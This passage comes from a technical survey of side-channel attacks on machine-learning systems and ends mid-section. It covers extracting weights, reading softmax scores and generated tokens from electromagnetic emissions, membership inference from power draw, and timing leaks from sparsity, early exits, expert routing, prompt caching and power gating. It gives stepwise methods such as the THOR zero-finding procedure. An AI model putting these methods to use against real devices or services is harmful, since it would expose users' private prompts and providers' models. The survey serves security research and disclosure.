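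For language models, the number of candidates is a more serious obstacle than the number of weights. The six-minute figure applies to about 35,000 candidates. The 44-bit search in *Kraken* has about 500 million times as many, so at the same testing speed a single weight would take more than 5,000 years. *Kraken* describes the search as feasible for an attacker with enough computing power, given how few weights LoRA adds. I think that is too optimistic unless someone finds a way to split the search further, for instance by measuring the individual multiplications inside the tensor cores. Large data-centre GPUs would add another difficulty, because a model that fills the whole chip may require a separate probe for each of the chip's many processing blocks.

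Rakin reaches a similar conclusion about the field in the April 2026 post for SIGARCH. Side channels have revealed architectures on many kinds of hardware, but none can recover weights scalably and predictably for models with billions of parameters. Rakin considers an exact copy of a large model practically impossible and proposes functional equivalence as the realistic aim. If the victim's model computes $f(x)$, the attacker needs a model $g$ with $g(x) = f(x)$ for the inputs that matter to the attacker, and the weights of $g$ can be quite different. The attacker still has to identify the architecture first, but this may be the easier part, since many products use a variant of a known family such as Llama and the attacker only has to recognise which one.

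The results from *CSI NN* support the idea that a copy can be useful even if its weights are inexact. However, equal accuracy is a weaker property than functional equivalence. A network that misclassifies 1.84% of the test images and a copy that misclassifies 1.85% could still disagree on up to 3.69% of them. This may not matter to a thief who wants a working product, but it probably would to one who wants to prepare adversarial inputs against the original, because such inputs depend on where the two models' boundaries between classes lie.

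Rakin suggests using side channels to learn coarse facts about the weights. The attacker would train a substitute model on the victim model's outputs and use these facts to narrow the choice of substitutes. Useful facts include the sparsity (the share of weights equal to zero), the number of bits per weight and the signs of the weights. These should be easier to measure than exact values because chips increasingly do less work for zeros and for numbers with few bits, which changes the signal for many operations at once.

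An attacker can know something about the weights before measuring anything. Quantization, which converts weights to short integers, usually scales each block of weights so that the largest falls at the end of the integer range. As *Kraken* points out, an attacker who knows the scheme therefore knows that each block contains an extreme value.

How much work such facts would save an attacker is an open question. Knowing the sign of every 8-bit weight only halves the candidates for each, from 256 to 128. Knowing that many weights are zero could help more, particularly if the attacker also learned which ones. Rakin presents this as a research programme and calls for studies of how much the coarse facts improve later attacks. Existing attacks that combine side channels with training often assume that the attacker holds part of the victim's training data, which Rakin considers unrealistic in many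 settings.

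## Recovering inputs, scores and generated text from emissions

An attacker who wants a model's weights can record many runs until the noise averages out, but a user's photograph or question may pass through the chip only once. Attackers who want what a user sends or receives therefore take most of their measurements beforehand, on a copy of the device, and then need only a few traces from the target. Researchers have used this method to recover the scores of an image classifier on a microcontroller, the type of picture processed by a commercial accelerator, and single words generated by a language model on a Raspberry Pi. The language-model results are recent and come from laboratory conditions much narrower than ordinary use.

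### Learning the signal on a copy of the device

A profiled attack has two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs a similar device on known data, records a trace of each run and labels it with the secret value the device was handling. In the attack phase, the attacker records traces from the target and finds the label that best fits them. Correlation analysis requires a formula for how the signal depends on the data, such as a count of bits, whereas profiling estimates that dependence from examples and so can pick up effects that no simple formula includes.

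The classic method builds a template for each possible value $y$ of the secret. A template consists of the average trace $\mu_y$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_y$, which describes how noisy each moment of the trace is and how the noise at different moments varies together. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability density of a trace $t$ with $d$ samples is

$$\Pr[t \mid y] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d\,|\Sigma_y|}}\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(t-\mu_y)^T\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(t-\mu_y)\right)$$

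Given $N$ traces of the same unknown value, the attacker adds up the logarithms of these densities and picks the value with the largest total:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \Pr[t_i \mid y]$$

Suppose profiling shows that a chip draws 10 units of current on average when it handles the value A and 11 when it handles B, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. Five readings from the target are 11.2, 9.8, 12.1, 10.9 and 11.5. Each reading $t$ adds $(2t-21)/8$ to the log-likelihood of B relative to A. The five total 0.75, which makes B about 2.1 times as likely as A. If B is the true value, each reading adds 0.125 on average, so the attacker needs about 37 readings for odds of 100 to 1.

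A neural network can replace the templates and estimate $\Pr[y \mid t]$ directly from a trace, without assuming Gaussian noise. By Bayes' theorem, both methods give the same most likely value if every $y$ is equally common in the profiling data, which the attacker may have to arrange.

### Reading the scores from the softmax step

Coqueret and Sentieys used profiling against a classifier that returns no scores. The classifier was a neural network running on an ARM Cortex-M7 microcontroller at 216 MHz, and it recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images. Its inputs, weights and intermediate values were 8-bit integers. Its last step was the softmax function from NNOM, an open-source package for running neural networks on microcontrollers. Because classifiers built with NNOM can share this function, the attacker doesn't need to know the network's architecture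 or see its output label.

The NNOM function searches for the largest logit before it computes any probabilities. It loads each of the ten logits from memory into a register and compares it with the largest so far. The emissions during a load depend on the value loaded. The processor also reloads the current maximum for each comparison, so it loads some logits several times.

A trained classifier produces one high logit per image and keeps the rest low, so a profiling set of ordinary images would contain few high values, and the attacker would learn little about them. The team therefore changed the source code on their own board to make all values equally common, then recorded 1.9 million traces.

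The study compared three ways of using the profiling traces. Templates reached an average success rate of about 66% after 11 attack traces and never recovered the tenth logit. Logistic regression, a simpler model related to neural networks, reached about 80% after 10 traces. A neural network with three hidden layers recovered all ten logits within five traces.

The team then fed the recovered logits to ZOO, an existing method for crafting adversarial examples. Like other attacks that estimate the gradient from scores, ZOO normally needs an interface that returns those scores. Here, the attacker computed the probabilities from the logits instead. For comparison, the team trained a substitute network on labels from the target, crafted adversarial examples against the substitute and tried them on the target.

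| | Recovered logits with ZOO | Substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the target | 100% | 56.61% |
| Average size of the change to the image | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Requests | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100% success rate is partly because ZOO tests candidates on the target itself, so every example it completes succeeds by definition. Some searches run out of iterations without completing one. The changes to the images were also larger than with the substitute.

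Most of the physical attack's 1.9 million requests are for profiling, whose results the attacker can reuse against other NNOM models on the same type of chip. A substitute needs suitable training data and must be trained again for each new target. On the target, however, the physical attack takes five traces per iteration for up to 10,000 iterations. One adversarial example can therefore take up to 50,000 traces, more than eight times the 6,000 requests used to build the substitute.

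The team added a trigger signal around the softmax function to time the oscilloscope's recording. They consider this a minor aid, since softmax has a recognisable pattern in the trace. They also compiled the code without optimisation and tested only one package and one simple set of images.

A more serious gap is that Coqueret and Sentieys did not compare their attack with boundary attacks, which craft adversarial examples from labels alone. They left that comparison for future work. If a boundary attack needs only a moderate number of queries, an attacker who can see the labels has little reason to set up a probe. The physical attack would still be useful against a device that acts on its classification without revealing it.

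The same group later developed an attack that needs no profiling. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, used electromagnetic traces to find out whether individual neurons were active. At an input $x$ where a ReLU neuron switches on or off, its weights $\theta_i$ and bias $\beta$ satisfy

$$\sum_i \theta_i x_i + \beta = 0$$

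With enough of these switching points, the attacker can work out the weights and bias up to a common factor. A clustering algorithm sorts the traces into active and inactive, so the attacker needs no labelled recordings. The attacker must still know the network's architecture. The team copied a shortened version of MobileNet, an image classifier for small devices, and a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters. The copies agreed with the originals on 88.4% and 93.2% of predictions, and adversarial examples made with the copies transferred to the originals at rates of 95.8% and 96.7%. The 2023 substitute reached only 56.6%, but on a different network.

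### Recognising a user's input

Earlier physical attacks on inputs mostly tried to reconstruct the image, usually a small greyscale digit, and many required knowledge of the network's weights or circuit design. In *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*, Liu, van Hoek and colleagues (2025) argue that an attacker often needs much less than the whole input. For example, someone who wants to know whether a patient has a certain disease doesn't need the full medical report. Their attack, ScaAR, therefore predicts one attribute of the input, which in their experiments is the image's class.

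One target was an AMD board running a commercial neural-network accelerator, whose design is confidential, on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure). The other was a Raspberry Pi 3, which the team slowed to 600 MHz to suit their oscilloscope. They recorded one trace per image, with 10,000 images for each of two data sets and 13,000 for a third. Without averaging or aligning the traces, they trained a small neural network on 90% of them and tested it on the rest. Every task had ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

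| Device | Victim network | Images | Victim's own accuracy | ScaAR's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA board | ResNet18 | MNIST digits | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| FPGA board | ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 colour photographs | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| FPGA board | SqueezeNet | Ten ImageNet classes | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| FPGA board | Five-layer fully connected network | CIFAR-10 | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | LeNet5 | CIFAR-10 | 72.4% | 96.3% |

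ScaAR can be more accurate than the victim model because it predicts the image's true class, and the early layers may leak information that the victim later uses incorrectly. Two separate analyses traced the leak on the FPGA board to the first convolution.

The Raspberry Pi result is still surprising because the attack recognised the photographs from the device's emissions with 96.3% accuracy, which is higher than the study's best network achieved from the pixels. If the team recorded each class in turn, a slow temperature drift could have helped the attack tell the classes apart.

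Two controls are evidence against this explanation for a small MNIST network. The attack failed on an untrained version of the network, which suggests that the leak came from the trained network's calculations and not from transferring the image to the chip. When the team removed and remounted the measurement setup on the FPGA board, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. Neither control covered the Raspberry Pi.

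*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) describes an attack that aims to recover the input image itself, using a sensor inside the chip. The attacker rents part of the FPGA where the victim's model runs and builds a circuit that measures tiny changes in signal delay, which depend on the supply voltage. The attack produced colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, compared with the 28 by 28 grey images of earlier attacks with such sensors.

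These images contain less stolen information than their size suggests, because generative software added colour and plausible detail. The victim circuit also ran only the first layer of a network. Cloud providers currently assign each FPGA to one customer at a time, so this attack has no direct commercial target yet.

### Reading words from a language model

Attacks through the processor's caches can recover tokens from a language model on a local machine, but the attacker must be able to run code on that machine. An attacker who can only get near the machine can still measure its emissions. Liu and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, on a Raspberry Pi 5 slowed to 300 MHz. The length of the emissions trace revealed the number of output tokens, and a statistical test distinguished the processing of "H" (from "Happiness") from that of "Sad" (from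 "Sadness"). The pilot didn't try to identify an unknown word.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues took this step. They attacked Llama 3.2 1B running on a Raspberry Pi 5's main processor. *Kraken* had targeted the same model on a graphics card. They held a probe against the underside of the board, below the processor, and focused on the last calculation before the model chooses a token. In this calculation, the matrix $W$ converts the hidden state $h$, which is the output of the earlier layers, into logits. In this model, $h$ has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

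The calculation takes about 263 million multiplications, and each number in $h$ enters 128,256 of them, so one run gives the probe many chances to detect that number's effect. The processor repeats the same operations for every token, using integers stored at fixed positions in memory. $W$ is public, so an attacker who can estimate $h$ can compute the scores for the whole vocabulary.

#### Profiled and unseen words

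The team chose 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and recorded 2,415 traces of each. They used a fixed prompt to make the model reply with "hello" and then the word, so the word was always the second token. They turned the traces into spectrograms, which are images of how strong each frequency is over time, and trained an image classifier on them. It identified the correct word in 97.2% of test traces, while networks given the raw traces were correct only 5% to 7% of the time. With 250 training traces per word instead of about 1,700, the classifier's accuracy was still 89.0%.

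This classifier can only answer with one of its 50 words, even when the model generates a different one. For medical words outside the list, it often gave a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker who believed those answers would get the word wrong but could still learn that the conversation was about health.

The second attack estimates the hidden state and multiplies it by $W$ to rank all 128,256 tokens. For the 50 profiled words, the right token came first in 94.3% of traces. This result is not very general, because all these traces came from a single prompt template. A given word always has the same hidden state in that template, so the network had only 50 hidden states to learn.

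The better test used 25 words the team had left out of training. At first, the median rank of the correct token was 1,327. Hidden states share a large component whatever the word, so the team subtracted their average and trained the network on the remainder, which improved the median rank to 443. They then trained it to rank the correct token above the rest of the vocabulary, and the median rank fell to 54. The final version placed the correct token in the top 100 for 67.0% of traces but never in the top 5.

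A random ranking would have a median of about 64,000, so the signal carries information about words the attacker has never profiled. Even the errors can be informative. For "clinic", the guesses from an intermediate version included words such as "doctor" and "patient". A language model could perhaps use the surrounding words to choose among the top 100 candidates, but the study only attempted to recover single words, not sentences.

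It is also uncertain how well a profile made with one prompt would work in a free conversation. The team compared hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.82 for the same word under different templates and 0.71 for different words under the same template. The word therefore affects the hidden state more than the template does, but the template also has an effect.

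#### From the hidden state to the prompt

The third attack tries to reconstruct the user's prompt from the model's hidden state, which depends on everything the model has read. The team ran about 2.6 million prompts through the public model in software and trained a second language model to turn the hidden states back into prompts, all without physical measurements. They then gave this second model hidden states estimated from emissions. Its reconstructions contained the secret keyword for 88.7% of 1,024 test prompts. One reconstruction read "Write 'hello coping' once, with no extra words", which rewords the original prompt but keeps its meaning.

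The 88.7% is less impressive than it looks because the prompts were so uniform. Each one told the model to repeat the keyword, so the secret in the prompt was also the word the model was generating, which the previous attack could already identify in 94.3% of traces. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could recover symptoms that a real user describes but the reply doesn't repeat. The reconstructions had an average semantic similarity of 0.82 to the originals, but all the originals had the same form, so a reconstruction could score well by getting the general instruction right.

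The team also made all three attacks easier by fixing the processor's clock at 1,500 MHz and modifying the inference program to send a hardware trigger. The fixed clock made the final calculation last a steady 22.5 milliseconds, whereas a clock that changes during use would stretch and compress the traces. The trigger marked the calculation in each recording, but a real attacker would have to find it in a continuous signal. The training and test traces for the 50 words came from the same collection, so the headline figures don't measure how well a profile transfers to another device. Alhalawani and colleagues think that pattern matching could replace the trigger and that profiling over several sessions could handle changing conditions.

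### Detecting training data from power

The same approach can reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This attack, called membership inference, relies on the fact that models tend to be more accurate and more confident on their training examples. Ordinary versions detect this difference in the model's scores or labels. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) detect it in the power consumption of two microcontrollers, without access to the model's output.

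The attacker first trains four shadow models with the same architecture as the target, using separate data from the same source. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, the power traces from running these models on a copy of the device can be labelled "member" or "non-member". The attacker then trains a classifier on the labelled traces. To test a record, the attacker submits it to the target five times, averages the traces and passes the result to the classifier. The attacker must know the record's true class and the target's architecture.

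The table gives results for a small fully connected network on a 32-bit microcontroller. AUC is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data set | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | AUC from full probabilities | AUC from labels only | AUC from power | Members found by power at 1% false positives |
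|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 92% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 83% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 6.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 94% | 19% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 19.7% |

Across all the networks and devices, the power attack beat the label-only attack in 11 of 16 configurations. The strongest leakage occurred near the end of inference, where the program compares the final scores to find the largest. Coqueret and Sentieys had exploited a similar comparison in the softmax function.

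The best results come from models that few people would deploy. The CINIC-10 network classified 94% of its training images correctly but only 19% of new ones. On an equal mix of training images and new ones, guessing that an image was in the training set whenever the model classified it correctly would be right about 87% of the time. The power attack was right 83% of the time, though without seeing the label. When Sanjaya and Mishra restricted the test to correctly classified images, the AUC fell from 0.9065 to 0.6851. Most of the attack's advantage therefore came from detecting whether the model was right. More training data also weakened the attack, lowering the AUC on MNIST from 0.79 with 200 training images to 0.57 with 5,000.

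The last column of the table matters most for an accusation against a specific person. Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 were in the training data. Even with the CINIC-10 figures, an attack with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 10 non-members and only two members. For the MNIST network, the attack finds 1.4% of members at the same false positive rate, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing.

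### What local execution protects

Running a model on the user's own device keeps prompts and replies off the network and out of the provider's records. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, cite a 2026 case in which one misconfigured server exposed hundreds of millions of messages from an assistant service. An attacker with a probe, by contrast, has to approach each device separately.

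Running a model locally doesn't hide its computation from someone close enough to measure the device's emissions. Encrypting the device's storage doesn't help either, because the processor has to work on decrypted data. A thief can extract weights from a stolen device at any time, but a user's question produces emissions only while the model is processing it. The attacker therefore needs a probe in place while the user is querying the model, unless the device processes private data unattended. Liu and colleagues describe a hidden antenna that records a locked phone's emissions while the phone labels its owner's photographs in the background.

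Software on a server may report power consumption even when the model runs in a data centre, where outsiders can't attach probes. Fu and colleagues studied language models that compress earlier conversation into a fixed-size block of numbers called the recurrent state. In one of these models, some layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and the model selects six of them for each token. The selection depends partly on the recurrent state, so the same harmless follow-up question can activate different experts for users with different histories.

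The team detected the difference by processing a private session in a batch with 15 identical reference sessions. The reference sessions alone used 1,920 groups of expert calculations (40 layers × eight tokens × six experts). The private session added a group each time it chose an expert that the reference sessions hadn't. Extra groups made the batch take longer, and the power draw of the whole graphics processor, an Nvidia A100, dropped when the batch finished. An account without administrator rights could read that power draw every 20 milliseconds, even though the model ran in a separate partition of the chip. The team used the timing of the drop to infer the age of the private session's synthetic author.

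This attacker needed considerable access and prior knowledge. In the version closest to a real service, the server gave the attacker's account a handle to the private session and let it request the same continuation repeatedly. The attacker also knew the model, had labelled histories from other people, and could calibrate the measurements on the same machine.

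## Response times and shared hardware

An attacker who can't put a probe near a device may still be able to time it. Any customer of a cloud service can measure how long a reply takes to start. A program that shares a processor with a model can measure how the model's activity affects the speed of the program's own instructions. In 2024, researchers found seven commercial providers whose response times could reveal that another customer had recently sent the same long prompt. Attacks by programs on the same machine have recovered nearly complete conversations, but only under conditions that many installations don't meet.

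### Why efficient inference takes uneven time

A plain neural network performs the same operations on every input of a given size, so its running time depends little on the data. Engineers make inference more efficient by skipping operations, and how many they can skip often depends on the data. *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple criterion for a timing leak. If a function's running times over many runs on input $p$ have a different distribution from those on input $q$, an observer can infer the input from the running time.

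Four common shortcuts fail this test:

| Shortcut | What varies | The secret | Who can time it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping zeros | Duration of a matrix multiplication | Which weights or intermediate values are zero | Someone who can send chosen inputs and time the replies precisely |
| Early exit | Number of layers the model runs | The model's confidence, which depends on the input and the training data | Another customer, or a program on the same processor core |
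| Expert routing | Which sub-networks run, and for how long | The content of the prompt and the reply | Mainly a program on the same machine |
| Prefix caching | Delay before the first token of the reply | Whether someone recently sent a prompt with the same beginning | Any customer who shares the cache |

### Skipped zeros and early exits

A chip can save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix-multiplication unit built into the cores of recent Xeon server processors. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 clock cycles on average when the operands contained no zeros, 45,953 when half were zeros and 38,747 when all were.

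The attacker in *THOR* is an ordinary process on the same server, possibly on a different core, that sends inputs to the model and times the replies. A zero in the input saves time only if it meets a non-zero weight, because the product with a zero weight is zero anyway. The attack uses this fact as follows:

1. Generate a random input of 64 numbers, some of them zero, and a second input with the zeros and non-zeros swapped.
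2. Time both. If the difference exceeds a threshold, keep the slower one.
3. For each of the 64 positions, count whether the slower input had a zero or a non-zero there.
4. After many rounds, compare the two counts. They are roughly equal where the weight is zero, while non-zeros dominate where it isn't.

This attack identified every zero among 64 weights in 50 minutes. The positions of the zeros are among the coarse facts that Rakin suggested collecting to narrow the search for a substitute model. At the same rate, a billion weights would take nearly 1,500 years. The test network also had only one layer, so the attacker could choose which numbers were multiplied by the weights.

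Skipping multiplications by zero can also expose information about users, because the ReLU function turns many intermediate values into zeros and the input determines which ones. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a timing attack that predicted a network's classifications from the multiplications it skipped. *SparSEEty* (2026) applies the idea to language models, extracting tokens from serving systems that exploit sparsity.

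An early-exit network stops partway through if its confidence is already high enough, so easy inputs finish sooner. Akinsanya and Brennan were the first to demonstrate timing channels in networks that adjust their computation to the input in this way. Their attacker is another customer of the same model who can time the responses to a victim's queries. Exit times depend on the model's confidence, so an attacker can also use them for membership inference.

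How much an adaptive network leaks depends on its design. Akinsanya and Brennan (2026), in *FedLeaks*, note that some of these networks aren't vulnerable at all, and that an attacker's success depends directly on how vulnerable the target is. They also consider federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and an attacker who takes part can influence how much the finished network leaks.

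### Routing between experts

One of the models Fu and colleagues attacked was a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few small expert networks for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, another model of this type, has 64 experts per layer and uses six at a time. That allows about 75 million combinations, so one layer's selection could in principle distinguish far more tokens than any vocabulary contains. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) explores this possibility, but it does not cover how to extract the selections from physical measurements and describes its contribution as mainly theoretical.

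Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, did extract them. The signal differs between the two stages of inference. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, so an observer can learn only each expert's load, meaning how many prompt tokens it handles:

$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{i,t}$$

Here $S_{i,t}$ is 1 if the router sends token $t$ to expert $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. A ten-token prompt produces 60 assignments in each layer, and the observer learns how the 60 divide among the 64 experts but not which tokens went to which experts. Because the model generates its reply one token at a time, the observer also learns the set of experts used for each token of the reply.

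To check whether these patterns depend on private content, the team recorded them directly from the software. Prompts about the common cold and about haemophilia produced significantly different loads in 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. Prompts about liver cancer and about colon cancer did so in only 85, so similar topics are harder to distinguish but still produce different loads.

The team then measured the routing from outside the model's process. On a CPU, their program tracked how much of the cache each expert displaced and which parts of the model's memory the processor had recently used. On a graphics card, they used the performance counters and the cache of recent memory-address translations. The attacks inferred patients' private inputs in healthcare records with 99.8% success and reconstructed replies with 92.8% success.

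The CPU attacks require the attacker to run a program on the same core as the victim and to share a model library with it. The GPU attacks require a shared library and access to the performance counters. In the cloud, the attacker would rent a virtual machine on the same physical server as the victim.

Routing can also leak information through a model's outputs, without the attacker measuring response times. In some designs, each expert picks which tokens to process from a whole batch, so one user's tokens compete with another's. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploited this on a two-layer version of the Mixtral model, using about 100 queries per stolen token. The attack requires the attacker's queries to be in the same batch as the victim's.

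### Prefix caching

Of the four shortcuts, prefix caching requires the least access to exploit. A language model computes intermediate numbers, called keys and values, for each token of a prompt. In most current models, these depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, a server that has kept the earlier keys and values can reuse them for the shared tokens and start computing at the first difference. "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse work from "The quick brown fox jumps", but "A quick brown fox jumps" can't, because the first word is different.

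Suppose a server takes 0.1 milliseconds to process each prompt token. The reply to a new 5,000-token prompt then starts after 500 milliseconds. If the server has already stored the results for the first 4,750 tokens, the wait falls to 25 milliseconds plus the time to fetch those results.

The privacy risk depends on who shares the cache. If each user has a separate cache, users can learn only about their own earlier prompts from a fast reply. A cache shared within an organisation could let an employee learn about a manager's prompts. With a global cache, any customer could test whether another customer has recently sent a particular text.

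#### The audit

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for all three arrangements using two ordinary customer accounts, one as the victim and the other as the attacker. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces. The chance that two such prompts share their first 15 tokens is less than $10^{-25}$, so nobody else's traffic could have put them in the cache.

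To attempt a cache hit, the victim's account sent a random prompt, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. To produce a miss, the attacker's account sent a fresh random prompt. The team limited each reply to one token, so the total response time was also the time to the first token. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order.

Network delays and server load make individual timings unreliable, so the audit compares whole distributions. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of attempted hits that finished within time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for misses. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, uses the largest gap between them:

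$$D = \max_t \left(F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right)$$

Without caching, both procedures produce misses and $D$ should be small. For 250 timings on each side, the probability of a gap of at least $D$ arising by chance is approximately $e^{-250D^2}$. The team required a probability below $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.27. This means that at some time limit, the share of attempted hits that had finished had to be at least 27 percentage points higher than the share of misses that had finished. Corrections for repeated testing raised the required gap slightly. Even the most expensive tests used only about 34 million prompt tokens, which cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

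#### What it found

In September and early October 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers. They detected caching at eight and global cache sharing at seven.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 0.80 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.84 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.77 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.71 |
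| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | Global | 0.78 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Global | 0.90 |
| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | Global | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | Organisation | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | Organisation | 0.79 |

Average precision measures how well a single timing separates attempted hits from misses. Guessing would score about 0.5. The Replicate figure comes from timings the server reported, and the others from timings the customer measured. In most cases detection needed only one request from the victim, but it needed 25 for the embedding model at OpenAI and Azure, possibly because requests went to several servers with separate caches.

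The two results at organisation level matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had documented, which is good evidence that the test works. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the audit found no difference in DeepSeek's response times even though DeepSeek disclosed in its replies that it cached prompts.

The timings also revealed a detail of a model's design that OpenAI had not published. Work can be reused across prompts with different endings only if the numbers computed for each token don't depend on later tokens. This is true of the "decoder-only" design behind most chatbots, but in many embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers for search), every token can depend on every other. The audit therefore showed that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer.

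Gu and colleagues reported the results to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publication. At least five made changes, such as ending global sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out in February 2025.

#### What an attacker could learn

The audit shows that an attacker can test a guess about a prompt, but not that they can read the prompt itself. Gu and colleagues tried and failed to extract prompts one token at a time by testing which continuation of a known beginning was already in the cache. They couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one wrong token makes every later guess wrong. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

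Detection also got worse as prompts became shorter. It was fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens and approached chance as the length fell towards zero. A long document that the attacker already has is therefore a better target than a user's short private question. A fast reply would suggest that someone else had recently submitted the document, but would not reveal who. Forms with a long fixed text and a few private fields might also be vulnerable if the attacker can list the likely entries.

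### Power gating and GATEBLEED

Chips save energy by switching off idle parts, a technique called power gating. A part that has been off needs time to power back up, so its first operation is slow. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), in *GATEBLEED*, found that Intel's AMX unit shuts down in stages. Depending on how long the unit has been idle, one multiplication takes about 50, 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles. On the test server, the longest delay was about 10 microseconds.

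The attacker runs a program on the same core as the model. The program waits for the AMX unit to enter a low-power state, lets the model run, and then times its own AMX multiplication, which is faster if the model used the unit recently. The attacker doesn't need to see the model's output or time its reply.

The team tested this on small models they built themselves:

| Target | What the attack infers | Accuracy | False positives |
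|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with two experts, at least 8 layers apart in depth | Which expert ran | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with gaps of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 layers | Which expert ran | 98%, 96%, 90%, 82%, 69% and 46% | 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 25% and 48% |
| Early-exit image classifier | Whether it stopped early | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Early-exit transformer | Whether it stopped early | 100% | 0% |
| Early-exit transformer | Whether an input was in the training data | 81% | 16% |

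The perfect score on expert routing depends on an unusual model design. One expert had 24 layers and the other between 10 and 22, so they kept the AMX unit busy for different lengths of time. With a gap of two layers, the attack did no better than guessing. Most mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, so the score is weak evidence that the attack would work on a model like DeepSeek-V2 Lite.

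The early-exit result is more convincing. The team made the short and full paths through the image classifier take essentially the same total time, so an attacker who only timed the replies would be unable to tell them apart. The exit was still detectable through the AMX unit, though the AUC fell from 1.0 when the exit skipped four layers to 0.85 when it skipped two.

The membership result needs the same caution as Sanjaya and Mishra's attack on microcontrollers. If 10 of 1,000 people were in the training data, an attack with these error rates would correctly flag about eight of them and wrongly flag about 158 others.

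Some of these leaks may also be measurable over a network. In the early-exit transformer, inference times for inputs in the training data and inputs outside it differed by about 500,000 cycles (a quarter of a millisecond). Response times over one network hop had a standard deviation of about 30,000 cycles, so the 500,000-cycle difference should stand out. An attacker looking for a single 20,000-cycle wake-up would have to average response times over many requests.

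Intel confirmed the findings. In June 2024 Lenovo, which made the test server, released a firmware update that blocks the variants using the deepest sleep stages. The update didn't stop *THOR*, which Dizani and colleagues tested on both the old and new firmware.

### How one program watches another's cache

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small memories that are much faster than main memory. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, measured about 100 cycles for a read from the cache and 370 for one from main memory. Programs that the operating system keeps apart often still share caches, and each can use this difference in speed to find out what another has been reading.

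The most precise method, Flush+Reload, works on memory that the attacker's and victim's programs share, such as a file that the operating system has loaded once for both. The attacker removes one piece of that memory from the cache, waits briefly and then times a read. If the read is fast, the victim must have used that piece during the wait. Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, lets the victim run and checks which of that data has become slow to read. This shows only which region of the cache the victim used, and many memory addresses map to each region.

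Early cache attacks on neural networks tried to recover the architecture. Mohammadi and colleagues list Cache Telepathy (2020) among the attacks that reconstruct image classifiers by probing shared mathematics libraries. These libraries multiply large matrices block by block, so an attacker can infer the matrices' dimensions, and so the layer sizes, from the number of calls. DeepSniffer, also from 2020, inferred the architectures of models running on GPUs from patterns such as the volume of memory traffic.

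#### Recovering tokens from the embedding table

Language models gave attackers a more direct target. Before a model can process a token, it looks up a list of numbers for it in the embedding table, which has one row per token. If the table starts at address $A_0$ and each row takes up $r$ bytes, the row for token $k$ starts at

$$A_k = A_0 + k \cdot r$$

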